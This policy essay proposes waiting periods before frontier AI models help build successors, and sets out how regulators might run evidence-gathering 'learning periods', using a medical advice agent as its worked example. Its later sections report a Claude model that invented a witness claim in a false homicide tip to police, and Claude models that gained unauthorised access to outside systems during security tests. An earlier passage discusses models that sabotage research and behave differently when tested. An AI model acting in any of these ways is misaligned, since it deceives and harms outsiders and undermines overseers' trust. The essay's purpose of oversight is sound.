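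Under the proposal, a company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Government testers or licensed outside organisations would examine the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as its employees. The government could block the model's release or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.

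The wait is mainly meant to slow AI development by preventing a new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. It could also reveal faults in the model. Amodei, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), writes that a delay gives human researchers more time to study a model "before it contributes to the next one". A model with a hidden fault could pass it on by writing flawed training code, and the fault would be harder to find once later models had been built on that code.

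By the rule of three, a model that showed no sabotage in 3,000 staged research tasks could still be sabotaging up to one task in 1,000. A company that then gave it a million tasks could get up to 1,000 sabotaged results. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same in tests as in real work, which is doubtful if it can recognise a test. Waiting to test a model is therefore more likely to expose a common fault than to show that a rare one is absent.

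This is a pause on one use of a model. The company could still use the model for other work, so people could learn from its ordinary operation during the wait. After 90 days, the company can go ahead unless an official extends the wait or blocks the model. The agency would need enough skilled staff to finish its tests in time.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Amodei says this let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. It is hard to judge from that number how serious the problems were, but it suggests that extra time is useful if a company assigns people to use it.

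### Too short, or too convenient

Several critics of the plan think its 14-day wait is far too short. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that Claude might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once rapid self-improvement begins. Six waits would add at most 84 days.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are small because, during the wait, researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two.

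In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. His organisation, the AI Futures Project, built the mathematical model that Gould and Bostock used, so the two results are not independent. Lifland supports the wait as a first step but would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China.

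These estimates measure how long the wait would delay AI from reaching a given level, not how much testers would learn. A 60-day wait that delayed superintelligence by only a week could still be worthwhile if testers found a dangerous fault and somebody acted on it. Lifland expects disputes over whether to act, because the science of risk assessment is too weak to settle which models are safe enough. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust the companies.

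David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, objects instead that the plan is "regulatory capture", meaning large companies would use regulation to keep out competitors. As VandeHei and Allen report, he argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of testing and evaluators, while the makers of small custom models cannot. Thierer makes the same argument against state AI laws.

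The charge of favouring large companies is weakest against the wait itself, which would apply only to a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities. Most start-ups would never face it, and it would reduce the leading companies' lead. The charge is more plausible against the requirements for testing and evaluators, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one that is about to catch up. Legislators could exempt small developers, but safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that anyone can download and alter.

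Much would depend on how Congress defined a frontier model. A threshold based on what a model can do would stay useful for longer than the computing-power thresholds that Dickinson and Frazier criticised, but someone would have to test smaller models to find out which had crossed it.

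## Designing an AI learning period

A legislature could design an AI learning period that gathers evidence and then forces a decision based on it. A few American regulators already work this way, though mostly with established products. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) looked for programmes of "planned adaptation", in which the government commits in advance to reviewing a rule and arranges to collect new evidence for the review. Only five of the 32 initiatives they examined qualified. Another six were promises to review rules every few years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had kept them.

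The best of the five is about air pollution. In 1977 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its air quality standards every five years, and it later gave the agency more money for research on airborne particles than the agency had requested. Studies showed that the smallest particles were most strongly linked to illness. The EPA changed its standard from all suspended particles to those under 10 micrometres, and later added a limit for those under 2.5. The agency often missed the five-year deadline and began some reviews only after somebody sued, but its standard did follow the evidence.

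In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence worked separately from those who changed the rule. The arrangements came from outside the agencies, usually from Congress, so a legislature that wants an AI learning period to work this way should write the details into the law. The learning period needs nine parts. As an example, suppose a state wants to let an AI agent advise adults with common infections without a doctor checking each answer.

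### Questions and scope

Before the first patient uses the agent, the state should publish its questions and the decision that each answer would change. For example:

- If the agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 consultations, the state will stop requiring a doctor's review.
- If it misses warning signs more often in patients over 70, the state will restrict it to younger adults.
- If patients often forget to mention their medicines, the state will require access to pharmacy records.

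The British financial regulator did a simple version of this with stablecoins and changed a formula afterwards. The OECD suggests checking whether a test plan, if carried out, would enable the regulator to choose between the possible endings. The American readiness indicators for human spaceflight would have failed this check because none had a pass mark.

Agreeing on the questions may take months, and the list may still miss the most important one. Few people would have asked in advance whether a robotaxi would drag a pedestrian while trying to pull over. The state should therefore keep part of its research budget for unexpected questions that come up later.

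The exemption should cover one use of AI and only the rules that prevent that use. Utah's acne pilot is a better model than the proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws. With such a narrow scope, a company whose model gives medical, legal and financial advice would need three exemptions. That is inconvenient for the company, but each kind of advice needs to be judged by experts in that field.

The state also needs people outside the exemption to compare with those inside it. *Learning from Regulatory Experience*, a recommendation from ACUS, the federal body that advises American agencies on procedure, calls variation "the key to agency learning". The state could choose half of the participating clinics by lot to start six months late. Those clinics would go without a possibly useful service for six months, but the state would get a planned comparison group, unlike the accidental one in the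 internet tax ban.

### Reports that regulators can add up

Companies should report serious harms within days and near misses every month, along with the number of consultations for each version of the agent. Harms are hard to interpret without that number, just as robotaxi crashes are without mileage. A company with no incidents should have to confirm this each month.

Small companies will object to the reporting work. Counting consultations is cheap because the software already logs them, but finding out what happened to patients afterwards is expensive. If each follow-up costs $10, following 100,000 patients costs $1 million, more than most start-ups could afford. The state could pay for the follow-up, or get the information from hospital records with patients' consent. It shouldn't exempt small companies from reporting, because a new company with few patients may have the least tested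 product.

The state also shouldn't rely on doctors to report the agent's mistakes. Such reporting goes wrong with medicines, according to McCray and colleagues, because a busy doctor has to suspect that the drug caused the problem, doubt a treatment he or she chose, and take the trouble to send a report. A clinic that chose an AI agent faces the same difficulties, so the state should also collect reports from patients and hospitals.

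Every company should use the same form, and the state should be able to search every field, which the drone regulator could not do with its waiver records. The form takes little work if the state designs it before launch. It may not suit new kinds of failure, so it should include a free-text box, and the state should revise it once a year.

### An evaluator outside the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board is a good model for the evaluator because it works separately from the regulators it advises. When McCray and colleagues wrote, it had made more than 10,000 recommendations for all kinds of transport, and the responsible authorities had carried out over 80% of them. An agency that reviews its own rule, which is the usual arrangement, is less likely to take a broad view. Wiener and Bennear (2019), in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis*, argue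 that this arrangement suits only some of a review's aims, notably making that one rule cheaper.

A government institute, a university or an audit firm could do the evaluation. If companies hire the evaluator, it has a reason to please them. The state could instead charge companies a small fee per consultation and choose the evaluator itself. The budget has to cover research as well as reading reports, because the drone regulator could not direct research at its test sites without paying for it.

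The regulator still needs some experts of its own, or it will have to accept whatever the evaluator recommends. Fodouop (2023) makes this point about driverless cars, urging the federal safety regulator to build the technical knowledge it needs to adjust its rules as crashes reveal problems.

Trade secrets are a harder problem, because the evaluator needs the conversation logs, the agent's instructions and access to the model, and companies will worry that the evaluator's staff might later work for a competitor. The law could let the evaluator inspect these on the company's own systems and bar its staff from joining a competitor for a year or two. The bar would make hiring harder, but without a legal right of access the evaluator would depend on companies' consent, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. A company is most likely to withdraw that consent when the results are bad.

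The state should then publish quarterly counts of consultations, harms and near misses for each version of each company's AI. Patients' details, training methods and unrepaired security flaws should stay private. Companies will object that bad luck could ruin them. If a start-up has one serious harm in its first 2,000 consultations, newspapers might report a rate of 1 in 2,000, although the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 79,000 to 1 in 360. Publishing the range with the count would help, though some newspapers would still leave out the range.

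### Stopping early and drafting early

The law should specify what would suspend or end the trial, because officials who have promoted an exemption will be reluctant to decide this after somebody has been hurt. For example, the law might suspend the agent after three serious harms in the first 10,000 consultations. If the agent's true rate of serious harm is 1 in 2,000 consultations, it would be suspended about 88% of the time. If the true rate is 1 in 30,000, it would be suspended by bad luck only about 0.5% of the time.

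A company that has already reported two harms has a strong reason not to report a third. The penalty for hiding a harm should therefore be far heavier than the consequences of reporting it, and the Cruise case suggests that losing a permit deters companies more than a fine does. The company also needs a plan for handing patients over to doctors on the day the agent stops.

Regulators should draft the permanent rule during the learning period, and the law should let them publish the draft and consult on it. Otherwise the rule may come years after the period ends, as it probably will in human spaceflight. A published draft would reduce the breathing space companies were promised, and they may object. But nobody could enforce the draft until the period ended, and companies could see from it what evidence the regulator still lacked. The main drawback is the staff time required, some of which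 would be wasted if the results changed the plan.

### Choosing the default

The state has three main choices for the default at expiry.

| If nobody acts by the end date | Companies' incentive | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The full rules return | Supply favourable evidence and press for an extension | Patients lose a useful service, or the trial goes on for years |
| The exemption continues | Wait, and withhold unfavourable evidence | A temporary exemption becomes permanent without a review |
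| A prepared rule takes effect | Supply whatever evidence the rule rewards | The rule is out of date or sets the wrong threshold |

If the full rules return by default when the learning period ends, companies have to make the case for extending their exemption, as Britain's e-scooter firms do, but they may win one short extension after another. If the exemption continues by default, a company with a poor safety record benefits from disclosing little.

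*Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016) supports stricter measures, in the form of temporary halts that would protect the public and give regulators more time to act while they experiment. A halt makes sense if the first failure could kill thousands of people. Halting an AI agent that gives advice on infections would exclude the patients whose experience the state wants to study, although the state could still test the agent on stored cases.

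The best default here is a rule prepared in advance that rewards complete evidence. A company could operate without a doctor's review if its records were complete and showed a serious harm rate below 1 in 10,000. If its records were incomplete, a doctor would have to approve every answer. The company would then lose by withholding data, which can benefit it under the other two defaults.

Bennear and Wiener, in *Instrument Choice for Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies*, distinguish rules that adjust automatically from rules that a regulator has to revise. In their example of automatic adjustment, a carbon market in the north-eastern United States releases extra permits from a reserve when the price gets too high. Automatic adjustment is faster, but they recommend it only if the regulator already has enough data to set the thresholds. Regulators usually lack that data early in an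 AI learning period, so the state should set a provisional threshold at the start and let the regulator revise it once, with published reasons, at least six months before the period ends.

Companies will still complain about legal uncertainty, with some justification. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Trial and Error* (2019) notes that people need some stability to plan, and that changing course is hard once they have spent money they cannot recover. A prepared rule reduces the uncertainty by letting investors read the conditions early, although, as with any safety test, they won't know in advance whether the product will meet those conditions.

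Companies may also behave better than usual while they are being monitored. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), which recommends adaptive regulation as the normal approach to new technologies, warns that companies may respond to rules by getting around them. The reporting duty should therefore continue after the learning period ends.

The law can limit the regulator to one six-month extension, available only to companies with complete reports and only after the evaluator has published what evidence is missing. It cannot stop a later legislature from granting more time, but that legislature would have to postpone a finished rule, which is more conspicuous than changing a date. The legislature could still make the postponement less noticeable by putting it in a long spending bill.

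### Parts that nobody has tried

Most of these parts have worked somewhere, but never all together. No government appears to have ended a learning period with a rule that automatically became stricter for companies with incomplete records, or to have given an AI evaluator both a legal right to inspect commercial models and a guaranteed budget for the length of an exemption. No AI sandbox has published a formula for how much of a model's safety record carries over to its replacement.

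A 2006 plan for drug regulation came close to some of this. McCray and colleagues report that the US Institute of Medicine proposed a full review of each new drug after five years on the market. A partnership between government and industry would have funded the studies, so manufacturers would have helped pay for learning about their own products.

The parts might also work badly together. For instance, companies facing both an early-stopping rule and a strict default might settle complaints privately. The state should try the whole design on one modest use of AI before adopting it more widely.

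### A medical agent in numbers

The state's first question was whether the agent causes serious harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 consultations. By the rule of three, 30,000 consultations without a serious harm would show that it does, with 95% confidence. But an agent that caused serious harm in 1 in 30,000 consultations, a third of the limit, would have only a 37% chance of passing this test.

The state can make the test fairer by running it longer and deciding in advance to allow a few harms. Each plan in the table gives an agent exactly at the limit a 5% chance of passing, provided the state knows what share of harms goes unreported. The last column is the chance of passing for an agent that harms one patient in 30,000.

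| Serious harms allowed | Consultations needed if companies report every harm | Needed if half the harms go unreported | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 60,000 | 37% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 126,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 210,000 | 86% |

The plan that allows five harms seems the best of these, but about ten people would suffer serious harm during the trial if the agent were exactly at the limit. The state should therefore begin with doctors reviewing every answer, raise the number of patients in stages, and apply the early-stopping rule throughout.

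Comparing the agent with doctors would take more patients. If doctors seriously harm one patient in 10,000 and the agent harms two, the state would need about 185,000 consultations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It might do better to compare more common problems, such as missed warning signs.

Suppose half the harms go unreported and the state doesn't know it. If the state runs the 105,000-consultation plan and allows five reported harms, an agent exactly at the limit has a 57% chance of passing instead of 5%.

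The missing harms are so rare that the state would probably find none by telephoning 2,000 patients at random, but it could check a more common event instead. If 1% of patients make an unplanned hospital visit within a week, the state will find about 20 visits in 2,000 calls and can look up how many the company recorded. If the company recorded ten, its true reporting rate for these visits is probably between 27% and 73%. This is only a rough guide, because companies may report serious harms more reliably than ordinary visits, but it would reveal a badly incomplete record.

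Drug regulators have considered a similar approach. *Lessons of the Past* (Oye, 2016) describes adaptive licensing, in which a regulator conditionally approves a drug early for a limited group of patients. The regulator tracks these patients through registries and health records, since unobserved use adds nothing to the evidence, and changes the licence as results come in.

AI models change much more often than drugs. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 consultations a month and the company replaces the model every three months. Each version would handle 30,000 consultations, so it could pass only the harshest test, and only on the day the company replaces it. The 105,000-consultation plan would take ten and a half months and cover four versions.

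Pooling results across versions can hide a dangerous one. Over two years, eight versions would handle 240,000 consultations. If the first seven harmed nobody and the eighth harmed one patient in 5,000, the state would expect six harms in total. The average would be 1 in 40,000, well below the limit, even though the version in use would be twice as dangerous as the limit allows.

Testing only what has changed would take less work. Before each replacement, the company could run the old and new models on 30,000 stored cases. If their advice differed materially in 2% of them, doctors would need to read only those 600 cases, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each. If they found no unsafe changes, the rule of three would give an upper limit on the rate of new unsafe advice of about 1 in 10,000 cases. If the old version had already met the limit of 1 in 10,000, most of its record could then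 count towards the new version's, and the new version's limit would start at about 2 in 10,000, with at least 90% confidence.

Testing a new version on stored cases relies on those cases resembling new patients. It also misses some effects of conversation, because the new version may ask different questions and get different answers. The company should therefore give the new version to a tenth of patients first and keep the old one for the rest, which also provides a comparison group.

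### Incident-reporting laws

AI developers already have some duties to report incidents, but these laws mostly concern much larger dangers than one patient's bad advice.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Makers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days in most cases, 10 after a death, 2 for the most disruptive incidents | Little effect until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027 |
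| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" | Applies since August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of similar models | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

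Under the AI Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. Buscemi and colleagues note that the European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 proposes a common reporting form. Article 72 requires makers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale, which could supply the exposure data that incident reports leave out.

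California's list is narrower. It includes a loss of control that injures or kills someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. Companies send reports to the state's emergency services office, which is due to publish anonymized yearly summaries from 2027.

If bad advice from the medical agent put one patient in hospital, neither state law would likely require a report, although medical-device rules might. A learning period for such an agent would need its own reporting duty.

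### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing while it was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" for the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description.

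The website marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model submitted the tip on 18 July, and that Anthropic found it on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

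Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, the company would have met it, because the deadline runs from discovery. The law probably did not cover the tip, since nobody was hurt and the model was not trying to escape its developer's control. A stricter reporting deadline would have saved at most nine days. The design therefore needs to require companies to search for incidents as well as report them. For example, a company could have to check, within a week, every change an agent made to an outsider's website. Searching logs for submitted forms is much easier than reading every conversation for bad judgement.

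The narrow scope would have been a weakness here, because a learning period for medical advice would not have covered a test on random web pages. Nor had any regulator exempted Anthropic from anything. Reporting duties should cover internal tests of any agent that can affect people outside the company. Otherwise the public will be exposed to the least tested versions with no record of it.

The case for an outside evaluator is stronger because of an earlier set of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The company found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. While preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator, it came across transcripts the scan had missed, and these led it to the fourth case, which had happened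 seven months earlier. METR's involvement therefore helped uncover that case without METR having to read the records.

Those incidents also show why a regulator has to define exposure carefully. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of 1 in 47,000. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe, which makes four in 481 million, or 1 in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, mostly because the wider search included huge numbers of transcripts from work with little or no chance of reaching the internet. A useful denominator would count only runs where the model could have reached somebody else's system.

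Anthropic stopped the automated process that had produced the false tip and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. It said that new tools had blocked all the cases it described. That is reassuring about those cases, but an evaluator should also test the tools on cases the company has never seen.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This is a reasonable exception to full publication, provided that an evaluator can see the names. The police chose to identify themselves. If the search had taken one week and reporting had still taken nine days, they would have heard about the tip by 3 August.
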